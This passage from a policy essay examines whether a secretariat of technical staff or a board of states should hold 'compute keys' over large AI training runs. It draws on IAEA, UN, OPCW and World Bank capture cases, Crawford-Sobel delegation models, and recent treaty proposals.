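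States can deal with part of this problem by choosing the standard themselves before the staff begin. The Security Council tried this in resolution 1441, which sent the inspectors back to Iraq. The resolution defined a further "material breach" as false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations together with a failure to cooperate fully. This put the burden on Iraq, so Powell could argue that it was in breach without proving that it had any weapons. According to the United Nations, he argued on 5 February that a breach by this standard was "irrefutable and undeniable".

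But the governments on the Council still disagreed about what the inspectors' reports meant. Hans Blix, the former IAEA head, now led a separate UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 7 March he reported that Iraq was giving his inspectors prompt access and had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He also said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as "immediate" cooperation. In the United Nations (2003) record of the meeting, Powell credited the limited progress to the large military force near Iraq and wanted the Council to be willing to use it. The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, would not accept an ultimatum while the inspectors were reporting cooperation. They disagreed mainly about whether late cooperation under threat was good enough, which Blix's evidence could not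 settle.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studies European regulation, doubts that anyone can separate the tasks cleanly. According to a European Commission record of a 2002 discussion with him, scientists make many discretionary choices that largely determine what happens at the next stage. The officials who receive the results don't know enough to judge those choices, so when something goes wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. For example, American analysts studying the aluminum tubes concentrated on whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and found that they could. They would have done better to ask which use the tubes fitted best, but a politician who read only their conclusion might not have noticed the difference between the two questions.

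Majone's solution was to make the head of an agency responsible for both assessing a risk and managing it. Everyone would then know whom to blame. But someone outside the agency would still need enough expertise to recognize a bad decision and enough power to dismiss the head. At an international organization, this overseer would most likely be a board of states.

A less drastic remedy would be for staff to publish their main assumptions and give results under more than one standard. The test ban's data center already does something like this when it applies a government's own screening criteria. If a company were suspected of breaching its compute license, staff could report a 70 percent chance that it had hidden part of a training run and let the board decide whether that was enough. The board would still depend on staff for the estimate, which is hard to check for a single event, but it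 could no longer claim that the experts had made the decision.

### Who can make losers accept a decision?

Making an accurate finding doesn't give experts the right to decide what happens next. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make rules and try to get others to follow them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An institution could have either kind of legitimacy without the other.

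The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separates two sources of legitimacy. One is participation, where people accept a decision because they or their representatives had a say in it. The other is results, which *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf 1999) ties to a government's ability to solve problems. Schmidt calls these government by the people and government for the people, and adds a third source, the quality of the process in between. A secretariat's claim to authority rests mostly on results, while a board of states can also appeal to participation.

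Legitimacy matters most to those who don't get the decision they wanted. According to Scharpf (2009), shared beliefs about legitimacy help secure voluntary compliance with unwanted decisions, which reduces the need for controls. Voluntary compliance would matter even with compute keys, because a state that could make its own chips might leave the arrangement if it thought a refusal was unfair.

Majone and Scharpf drew different lessons from the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. Majone (2000) argued that the Commission was becoming more political, which made its regulatory commitments less credible. He wanted to give more power to independent agencies. Scharpf (2001), in *European Governance*, criticized the Commission's plan to strengthen its own role at the expense of member states. He thought this would go beyond what European institutions had the legitimacy to do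 and make them less effective, because European policy depended on consensus.

*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes agents from trustees by why governments delegate to them. Governments use an agent to save time or gain expertise, and they want it to act as they would have. They appoint a trustee because they don't trust themselves, or each other, to keep a promise later. A central bank is the usual example. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, so it gives the job to officials whom it can't easily overrule. A trustee who simply followed orders would be useless, because the government could still order it to break the promise. A companion article, *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone, 2001), puts the trustee's duty at the center of how such bodies should work.

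In practice, governments don't leave their trustees as free as this theory suggests. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation and tried to separate powers given to the Commission for efficiency from those given for credibility. Franchino found that legal constraints were, in general, more closely associated with the powers given for credibility, where the theory would predict fewer constraints.

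The IAEA's Director General is partly an agent, because he works under the Board's control, and partly a trustee, because he may not take instructions from any individual government. The trustee's role suits making findings. Every member benefits if it can believe the inspectors' reports about its neighbors, even though each might like to soften the reports about itself. Governments therefore share a reason to put accurate measurement outside their own control. They have no such shared goal when they decide whether a rival may train a larger AI model. A trustee making that decision would have to choose between their interests, which makes Scharpf's objection much stronger.

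But giving the decision to a board of states doesn't automatically make it legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane note that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so they have little legitimacy to pass on. Weak states may join an institution mainly because staying out would hurt them too much. Even in a democracy, voters have very little influence over what an international official does, because so many layers of government stand between them. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, argues that the conditions for electoral democracy don't exist at the global level, so a worldwide election wouldn't solve this.

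Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose a more modest standard. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid persistently violating basic human rights, provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and act in line with its stated rules and goals. They treat these as considerations to weigh, so an institution could fail one and still deserve support if the alternatives were bad enough.

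Some boards fail the requirement that conduct match stated rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Goldschmidt makes a similar complaint about the IAEA Board's treatment of South Korea and Egypt. Secretariats can also fail this requirement. In the UN's Oil-for-Food program for Iraq, companies paid illegal kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's procedures for accountability.

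Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these standards, because its staff and members know more about it than they do. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. They want institutions to justify important decisions in public and to give journalists, advocacy groups and legislatures enough information to challenge them. They admit that openness has drawbacks, since negotiators who bargain in public tend to take more extreme positions.

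On this view, a board that explains why it set a finding aside is more legitimate than one that drops the matter without explanation. Staff who refuse a license should likewise give their reasons. But AI companies would want to keep much of the evidence secret, including how they train their models, so outside critics of a compute authority might have little evidence to draw on.

### When it helps a board to let staff decide

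Decisions with clear losers are more legitimate when states make them, but a board may still get results it prefers by letting the staff decide. Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed what happens when an expert wants something slightly different from the person they advise.

Suppose a board has to decide how tightly to restrict a training run. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0 is the lightest restriction the board could consider right and 1 is the strictest. The right level, x, depends on technical facts that only the staff know. Before it hears from them, the board thinks every value of x is equally likely. The staff are more cautious than the board and want x + b, where b measures their bias. The harm from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen level and x, so doubling the error quadruples the harm.

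If the board decides without information, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the staff decide, they always choose x + b, and the loss is b<sup>2</sup>.

When a biased staff advises the board, its advice is believable only if it is vague. If the board believed everything the staff told it, staff with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, the staff would then exaggerate more, and precise numbers would soon become meaningless. But the staff can believably tell the board whether x is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The board then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If x is exactly 0.3, the staff want 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any lower x they prefer the board's response to "low", and at any higher x its response to "high", so they have no reason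 to lie.

With N categories, the average cost of advice is

1/(12N<sup>2</sup>) + b<sup>2</sup>(N<sup>2</sup> − 1)/3.

The first part is the cost of having only N possible answers. The second part arises because the staff's bias makes the categories unequal, and the widest ones produce the largest errors. The bias also limits how many categories can work, since 2N(N − 1)b has to be less than 1. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares advice with delegation in this version of the model, although his draft misprints the first part as 1/(12N). The corrected formula gives these average costs:

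| Staff bias (b) | Board decides uninformed | Board decides after the best possible advice | Staff decide freely | Staff decide under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.1, the board loses about a third as much by letting the staff decide as by taking their advice. Biased staff who decide use everything they know, and they are wrong by the same small amount each time. As advisers, they have to hold back detail to be believable, so the board makes larger mistakes. Once the bias reaches 0.25, their advice is useless, but the board still does better to let them decide than to guess, until the bias is about 0.29. At 0.3, guessing is slightly better.

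Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extended the basic result, finding more generally that someone in the board's position should give the decision to a better-informed agent as long as their disagreement is not too large compared with the uncertainty about the facts. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the board worse off unless the disagreement is extreme, probably because staff who expect a veto will choose what they think will survive it instead of relying only on what they know.

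For the same reason, the board has to bind itself. If it could change the staff's decision afterward, it would infer x from their choice and correct for their bias. The staff would expect this and start exaggerating, and the board would again get only vague advice. The staff might not believe an ordinary promise not to interfere. The promise would be more credible if they held the compute key, because the board could not issue or withhold a license without them.

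A cap is usually a better safeguard than a veto. The board tells the staff in advance that they can choose any level of restriction up to 1 − b, where b is their bias. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7, so the staff would choose x + 0.3 when x is below 0.4 and 0.7 otherwise. The cap reduces the average loss from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the 0.083 from guessing. But the board has to know how biased the staff are to set the cap correctly.

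### Where the model fits badly

Many of a board's decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether a state is in non-compliance or whether to grant a license. For these decisions, the advantage of letting staff decide can disappear. Suppose the board wants to refuse a license when the danger is above 0.5 on the same scale, and the staff want to refuse when it is above 0.4. If the staff recommend refusal, the board knows the danger is between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7, so it follows the recommendation. If they recommend approval, the average is 0.2, and the board follows that recommendation too. The result is the same as if the staff had decided, including a refusal the board would not have wanted in the one case in ten where the danger is between 0.4 and 0.5. A board can therefore keep its vote on yes-or-no questions without losing information. Delegation is more useful for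 questions of degree, such as how large a run to allow.

The model also assumes that the staff can only make claims, which economists call "cheap talk". Inspectors can often show their evidence. For example, the Security Council didn't have to take ElBaradei's word about the Niger documents, because anyone with genuine letters from Niger's government could repeat the comparison. If governments can check the evidence like this, advice will work better than the table suggests. But it would be much harder for them to check a judgment about what an AI model that hasn't been trained yet might be able to do.

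Board members also disagree with each other about the right answer. Suppose the staff want restrictions 0.1 tighter than a typical member does. If another member wants restrictions 0.2 looser than the typical member, the staff's bias relative to that member is 0.3. If that member were deciding alone, it would rather guess than let the staff decide freely. A third member might agree with the staff completely and want them to decide everything.

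Members will also differ in how well they interpret advice. Ottaviani considers an adviser who expects some listeners to correct for exaggeration and others to take every word literally. If half the listeners are of each kind and the adviser's bias is 0.1, the adviser overstates the answer by 0.2. Those who correct for exaggeration subtract 0.2 and learn the truth, while the others err by 0.2, twice the adviser's bias. Each listener acts alone in this version of the model, so we can't use it to predict how a mixed board would vote. But it suggests that a report could mislead small governments with few experts even if larger ones understood it.

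At the IAEA, findings also pass through the Director General before they reach the Board. Liang models a similar chain, in which a junior official knows the facts but can reach the minister only through a senior official. At some levels of bias, the minister does better by deciding on this second-hand advice than by delegating the decision.

Some states also have intelligence services, so they are better informed than in the model. Suppose a government's own sources narrow the right answer to a range 0.3 wide. If it chooses the middle of that range, its average squared error is 0.3<sup>2</sup>/12, or 0.0075. That is less than the 0.010 that would result from letting staff with a bias of 0.1 decide. A member without such sources would still do much better to rely on the staff. Powerful states therefore have a reason, which smaller members lack, to keep decisions with the board. But the calculation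 works only if the intelligence is right. In 2002, most US agencies had narrowed the explanations for Iraq's tubes to a range that excluded the correct one.

Finally, the staff's bias is fixed in the model. If a board gave its staff the final decision, governments and companies would have more reason to influence them, and a bias that started at 0.1 might grow.

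## How can a secretariat or a state board be captured?

Governments and companies can try to influence both what an organization's staff report and how its member states vote. They rarely need to give orders, because a government can place its citizens in the posts it cares about, supply evidence that inspectors can't get elsewhere, or reward another government for its vote. Researchers have measured some of these methods at the UN and the World Bank, where data on money and appointments are public. Evidence for the others comes mostly from individual scandals, and people still dispute what happened in several of them.

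### Posts that belong to a country

The UN Charter bars staff from taking instructions from governments. In 1992 the General Assembly said that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a fellow national in a senior post. But *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, counts at least 30 senior posts that two or more nationals of the same state have held since 2007. Of these, 13 went to Americans. Americans have run UNICEF, the UN children's fund, since 1947, and French nationals have run UN peacekeeping since 1997.

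Kleine (2013), in *Trading Control*, explains why other states tolerate this. If one government wants to protect its state-owned companies and another wants stronger consumer protection, they could agree to support each other, but either might break the promise after getting what it wanted. The deal is safer if each informally controls the division it cares about most, because it can then block changes there. States therefore have a reason to respect each other's control of divisions within the secretariat.

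Kleine's main evidence comes from the European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from governments. Each commissioner has a private office, once made up mainly of fellow nationals. These offices grew from an average of four people in the late 1960s to 14 by the mid-1970s, and governments used them to object to proposals still being drafted. Kleine also cites an analysis of 70 legislative proposals from 1996 to 2000, in which the Commission's position was closer to that of the responsible commissioner's home country. Kleine doubts the more innocent explanation, that countries supply experts in the subjects they know best, because governments mostly appointed prominent politicians from their own parties.

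An agency's leader can also affect who works below them. Across 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, including the IAEA, the number of professional staff from a country grew about 4 percent a year faster when one of its nationals was the head or a deputy. Over five years, that would give the country about a fifth more professional staff than it would otherwise have. The number of its clerical and support staff, who have less influence over policy, did not grow faster.

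These figures show that governments compete for posts, but not that the people who fill them are biased. Relative to population, the countries with the most senior UN officials over the organization's first 60 years were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland, which could hardly dominate the UN. In *Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing*, Parízek (2017) studied 19 UN bodies and found that the most powerful states had more than their share of professional staff, but so did very poor states in many of them. Hiring from poor countries can give an organization the local knowledge it needs to work there.

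Some organizations have rules or customs to limit national influence. In 1999, the European Commission's president required each commissioner's private office to include at least three nationalities. The offices became more mixed, although commissioners got around limits on office size by using personal advisers. World Trade Organization members have an unwritten understanding that nobody chairs a committee on a subject in which their own country has a strong interest. Kleine suggests that organizations with a narrow range of work also have fewer divisions for governments to trade. A compute authority would probably be narrow, but that would make its few important posts more valuable. Governments would compete hard to choose the engineer in charge of the machine that signs licenses.

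### Depending on a government's intelligence

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had no intelligence service of its own when the Security Council sent it to disarm Iraq in 1991. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Governments also gave it information about Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium, which helped it expose a secret biological weapons program in 1995.

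Because Iraq kept hiding evidence, UNSCOM also began listening to Iraqi security forces' communications, using equipment and analysts from friendly governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used these operations to spy on Iraq's military for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also alleged that UNSCOM's American deputy head had arranged for the CIA to approve sending U-2 film to Israel for analysis. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for any government, and US officials said the eavesdropping was meant to support the inspections.

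The allegations discredited UNSCOM even among governments that wanted Iraq disarmed. Its inspectors had left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq never let them back in. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the team that Hans Blix led in 2003. The UN employed the new inspectors itself, and Blix insisted that they receive intelligence from governments but give none in return.

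Blix's rule makes it harder for a government to use inspectors as spies, but a government can still steer them by sharing evidence about its enemies and withholding evidence about its friends. Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting their own samples, buying commercial satellite images and checking each government's information against other sources.

Iran accuses the IAEA of failing to do this, and of helping to justify the Israeli attack with Grossi's May 2025 report. In a US television interview that June, Grossi replied that the report mostly compiled earlier findings, and that nobody could believe it had caused the war. The uranium that inspectors found in samples they took themselves is a better answer to the charge of relying on Israeli forgeries.

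The evidence of American influence is more direct for Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano. A leaked US diplomatic cable from October 2009 reported that Amano, who was about to take office, had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on important decisions, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. The cable is an American account of private conversations, and it doesn't show that he changed any finding. In 2017 and 2018, he repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, even though the US president, Donald Trump, wanted to abandon it. A Director General who sympathized with a powerful state could still report facts it disliked, at least when the measurements were clear.

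### When managers change the results

Managers can distort a finding after honest analysts have produced it. The clearest example comes from *Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board had hired to investigate, reported on how staff had produced two editions.

In 2017, a draft ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had told the Bank's leaders that they were unhappy with their country's ranking. At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital and needed China's support. WilmerHale found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score. Staff changed some of the data, and the published report ranked China 78th.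 WilmerHale also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition, which let the country replace Jordan as the most improved.

Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her. The IMF's board judged that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job. The problem with the data was less in doubt, because the Bank's own review had already put China back at 85th in December 2020. The Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* on the day it released WilmerHale's report.

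The Bank's managers wanted China's money and support, and the analysts worked for those managers, so China didn't have to bribe an analyst or place one of its citizens on the team. A compute authority that depended on fees from a few AI companies could have the same problem if one of them complained about a safety finding.

The dispute over the OPCW's work in Douma is harder to judge. An attack in this rebel-held Syrian town killed dozens of people on 7 April 2018. In March 2019, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. Two former inspectors objected. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had concluded in an assessment, later leaked, that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. This would have pointed away from the Syrian government, since the rebels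 had no aircraft. Brendan Whelan had complained in June 2018 that edits to a draft report made the evidence for chlorine look stronger than it was.

The OPCW commissioned an investigation into the leaks. In February 2020 its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that the two men had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. According to Arias, Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had done his study without authorization, and Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. Henderson's supporters dispute this account of his role. In January 2023, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people.

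The later investigation makes the official account more likely, because a different team spent much longer on the evidence. It probably won't satisfy people who think the OPCW's managers suppress dissent, since the second team worked for the same managers. The investigation into the leaks couldn't settle this either, because it examined how confidential documents got out and did not retest the science. In the *Doing Business* case, by contrast, outside investigators could compare the draft rankings with the published ones and read the emails sent in between.

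An organization could make both problems easier to resolve by keeping every draft and letting analysts attach a signed dissent to a finding. The board could also hire outside auditors to check how managers had handled the dissents. Some dissents would be wrong, and governments would quote them anyway, but publishing them with a reply would do less damage than having them leak.

### Staff who protect their own organization

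Staff can also be biased without any government's influence. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that international bureaucracies develop their own rules and ideas about their purpose, and may follow them even when this defeats the organization's goals. One of their main examples is the UN's response to the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. After a disastrous mission in Somalia, UN peacekeeping staff feared that another failure would threaten the UN's future. They treated the killing in Rwanda as a civil war in which peacekeepers should stay neutral, and did not press the Security Council to intervene.

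The staff of a compute authority could become too cautious, even if every one of them was honest. If they reported that large training runs had become safe, governments might cut their budget or close the organization. If they approved a run that caused a disaster, people would blame them, but few would notice the benefits lost when they refused a run.

It is unclear how common such self-protection is. *What international bureaucrats really want* (Ege, 2020) reviewed 39 journal articles and found that most portrayed international staff as responsible, and as less selfish than economic theories of bureaucracy would predict. States have nevertheless strengthened their oversight, partly because they thought some staff had exceeded their mandates, according to *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt and colleagues, 2022). Oversight can also be a route to capture,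 because states can pressure staff by withholding budgets, removing agency heads or imposing sanctions on individual officials.

### Paying for votes

A simple way to capture a board is to pay governments for their votes. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and can't be reelected immediately, so researchers can look for vote buying there by comparing the aid a country receives before, during and after its term.

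*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that between 1946 and 2001, a developing country's aid from the United States rose by an average of 59 percent while it was on the Council. That estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, but the pattern over time is more convincing. Members received almost 170 percent more US aid than usual in the third of years when the Council was most in the news, and no extra aid in the third when it was least in the news.

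Other explanations fit this pattern less well. Aid didn't start rising before countries were elected, as it should have if they won seats because they were becoming more important. It also returned to roughly its old level within two years after their terms, when it should have stayed high if serving on the Council had drawn attention to their poverty. And countries often begin campaigning years in advance, so they couldn't easily have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

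Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected the voting data that Kuziemko and Werker lacked: 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. When temporary members voted with the United States every time in a given year, their US aid rose by about 42 percent, and their loans from the IMF and the World Bank each rose by about 51 percent. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase. The difference between the two groups was clear for US aid and IMF loans but could have been due to chance for World Bank loans. The study controlled for how closely countries sided with the United States in the General Assembly, so general friendliness probably doesn't explain the result, but other hidden causes might.

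Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States tended to reward allies with its own aid and less friendly countries through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters and politicians were less likely to notice. For example, when Bangladesh joined the Security Council in 1979, it was voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly, and its US aid fell that year. But the IMF, which had committed nothing to Bangladesh in 1978, committed $85 million in 1979 and $400 million in 1980. In December 1979, Bangladesh supported a resolution calling on Iran to release its American hostages.

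A board seat can bring a country money even when nobody buys its vote. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, studied the World Bank's board, which approves the Bank's loans. They found that developing countries on the board received more than twice as much as others from the part of the Bank that lends mainly to middle-income countries, about $60 million more on average. They attribute this more to informal norms among board members than to votes. They found no significant effect at the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that serves the poorest countries, possibly because it divides much of its money by formula, which may leave board members less room to do each other favors.

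Money may also help states win a seat on a board. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), countries that give more aid are more likely to be elected to the Council.

A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy, because the buyer couldn't check whether a government had voted as agreed. But it would also prevent citizens and other states from holding that government responsible for its vote. A compute authority could avoid this trade-off for routine decisions by renewing ordinary licenses under fixed rules, so that nobody would gain by bribing a board member over them. Exceptional training runs would still need a vote.

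### India's vote on Iran

The best-known allegation of vote trading on the IAEA Board concerns India. In July 2005, US President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, even though India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The plan required Congress to change US law. That September, Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House committee that would consider the change, warned of serious consequences for India if it disregarded American concerns about Iran.

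On 24 September, India voted for the resolution that found Iran in non-compliance. Its foreign ministry said the same day that India opposed declaring Iran non-compliant but had supported the resolution because it kept the matter at the IAEA and left time for diplomacy.

The pressure became more explicit before the next vote. In January 2006 the US ambassador to India, David Mulford, said that the nuclear deal would die in Congress if India didn't vote to send Iran's case to the Security Council. The State Department said he was expressing a personal view, and India rejected any link between the two issues. India voted for the referral in February, and the nuclear deal won final approval in 2008. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time, said in 2007 that the United States had "coerced" India's votes.

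These facts show that American politicians and officials linked India's vote to the deal, and that India supported a finding it said it disagreed with. They don't prove that the two governments made an explicit bargain. India had its own reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb. It didn't want another nuclear-armed state in the region, and Iran had bought enrichment technology from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had helped India's rival Pakistan build its bomb. The resolution would have passed by a wide margin without India, although support from a large developing country made it harder for Iran to call the vote a Western campaign.

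The Board's finding may also have been correct, since Iran had clearly failed to declare nuclear work. But if governments vote in return for favors, no one can tell from their votes what they think of the evidence, and the accused state has a reason to reject even a sound decision.

### Voting with a bloc or for an ally

Governments often give up some independent judgment to vote with a group. At the IAEA, members of the European Union coordinate their positions, as do members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Suppose 11 of the Board's 35 members formed a group and always voted as most of the group wanted. An outside power could then gain all 11 votes by winning over only six governments.

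But a bloc can also protect its members. A small country that depends on American aid or Chinese loans can resist pressure more easily when a dozen others take the same position than when it votes alone. Breaking up blocs might therefore make individual votes easier to influence. Members of a bloc don't always vote together, though. In September 2005 India voted for the finding against Iran while many other developing countries abstained.

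States on a board also have to judge their friends, or states whose conduct resembles their own. Libya voted against the IAEA Board's 1993 resolution on North Korea, and Syria voted against its 2006 resolution on Iran. Both had secret nuclear programs at the time, so they had reason to fear a strict precedent. Favoritism toward American partners may also help explain why the Board treated South Korea and Egypt more mildly.

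The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accusing and accused states from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection, but it lets their allies vote. A ban that also covered allies would be hard to write, because states would disagree about who counts as one, and it could exclude much of a board whenever a major power was involved. Requiring each government to explain its vote in terms of the staff's findings would be more practical. Governments could still give false reasons, but critics could compare the reasons they gave in an ally's case with those they had given in a rival's.

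### Which kinds of capture are easier to detect and undo?

Placing nationals in key posts is the easiest method to spot, because anyone can find out who holds a senior job, and the UN system publishes yearly staff figures, such as CEB's *Personnel Statistics* (2025). But a list of nationalities doesn't show whose interests an official serves. In vote buying, the votes and payments are public, but researchers needed decades of data to detect a pattern across many cases, and a government can nearly always deny a particular one. Vote buying is even harder to trace when the payment is a loan from another international organization.

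Outsiders usually can't detect that managers have changed a result unless someone inside complains. The World Bank announced that it was looking into irregularities in *Doing Business* almost three years after it published China's altered ranking. Selective sharing of intelligence may be the hardest method to detect, because a government that withholds information about a friendly state leaves no altered document.

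A government that buys the support of board members often has to buy it again when the membership changes. On the Security Council, for example, it loses the support of a temporary member when that member's term ends. Rotation gives less protection on the IAEA's board, where the same states can keep designated seats for decades. Informal control of staff posts can last just as long, as the 77 years of American leadership at UNICEF show. Replacing one official may change little if the next comes from the same country and has the same sponsors.

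The two kinds of capture also cause different damage. If a board makes a bad decision after an honest report, governments can later use the report to reopen the case. If the report is false, even honest governments will probably decide wrongly. But a board with compute keys could do permanent harm with one corrupt vote to approve a dangerous training run, because withdrawing the license later would not erase copies of the finished model.

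### Could one state capture both bodies?

Dividing power between staff and states is a weaker safeguard if the same government can influence both. The United States comes close to doing so at the IMF and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes on both boards. According to Dreher and colleagues, managers shape their proposals in advance to avoid American opposition, and US officials take part in important discussions at the two headquarters, both in Washington. A proposal may therefore look like independent staff advice when it reaches the board, even though American preferences have already shaped it.

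Other states may knowingly accept some of this influence. Kleine summarizes an argument by the political scientist Randall Stone that smaller states let a dominant power take temporary control when its most urgent interests are at stake, in return for more favorable voting rules than their power would otherwise get them. Such a bargain might hold at a lending organization, where members can tolerate an unjustified loan. It would be much more dangerous for compute keys, because a dominant state would be most likely to call its own largest training run an urgent interest.

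A powerful state's influence has limits. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith argue that an international organization survives only if its members gain more from it than they lose from its bias toward powerful states. If the bias grows too large, members may leave or stop cooperating. Countries that can manage without the organization can threaten this more credibly, but few countries can make advanced chips.

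The dispute over Iraq in 2003 shows that even a determined superpower can fail to win over either body. The United States reportedly promised rich rewards to temporary members of the Security Council for supporting the war, but it could not assemble a majority. The IAEA's staff publicly rejected American claims about the aluminum tubes and the uranium from Niger. Other permanent members opposed the war and inspectors had their own access to Iraq, so the United States did not control all the votes or all the evidence. It then invaded without the Council's approval. A compute authority with working keys could physically prevent a training run it had not approved, so a government that wanted the run would have more reason to capture both bodies.

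## Should staff alone or states alone hold the keys to AI compute?

Governments can capture either the technical staff or the board of states, so an organization with compute keys might try to keep them from whichever it trusts less. It could leave the keys with its staff and bar states from interfering, or give them to states and limit the staff to advice. The more detailed published plans lean toward states, largely out of doubt that powerful governments would accept anything else.

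### What the proposals say about who decides

Early proposals left the question open. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four bodies that governments might create, including a commission to assess the evidence on AI and an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They wanted a "clear buffer" between the commission's experts and policymakers, who would be pursuing their own states' interests. But they wrote that it was unclear which procedures would make the standards organization both legitimate and effective.

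*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closer to compute keys by suggesting that several parties hold digital "votes" and "vetoes" over very large uses of compute. It named government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders. It called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, because a veto could give its holder enormous power. Voters would also need to know a good deal about each training run, including details its developer wanted to keep secret.

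A more specific draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop companies from building AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that some 2025 models exceeded. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body. The staff could turn down a developer that withheld data, and could pause a run that produced worrying abilities. But a run could start only if both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data center approved it.

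An Executive Council sits above the technical body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. It appoints and can recall the Director-General, and it determines whether a country has broken the agreement. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council can act only if both agree, so it probably could not find either country in violation. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and no vetoes.

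They also say they modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless its Executive Council votes to stop it, while the draft requires every member of its own Council to agree, so China could block an inspection in China. If the Council can't act, the draft lets individual countries respond to a dangerous project themselves, with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort.

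Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), presented as work in progress, describes a joint project that would give most of the control to one state. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

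The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note leaves out that second condition. Companies can buy up to 23 percent of the project but can't vote. If they bought all 23 percent and only the remaining 77 percent carried votes, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the votes. That is just over two-thirds, so it could make major decisions alone too.

Forethought adds a physical safeguard by giving leaders of all the founding states access to "kill switches" in the project's data centers, in case the United States tried to take over the centers. The note does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. It describes no permanent technical staff, apart from an expert committee that might decide when the project had achieved AGI.

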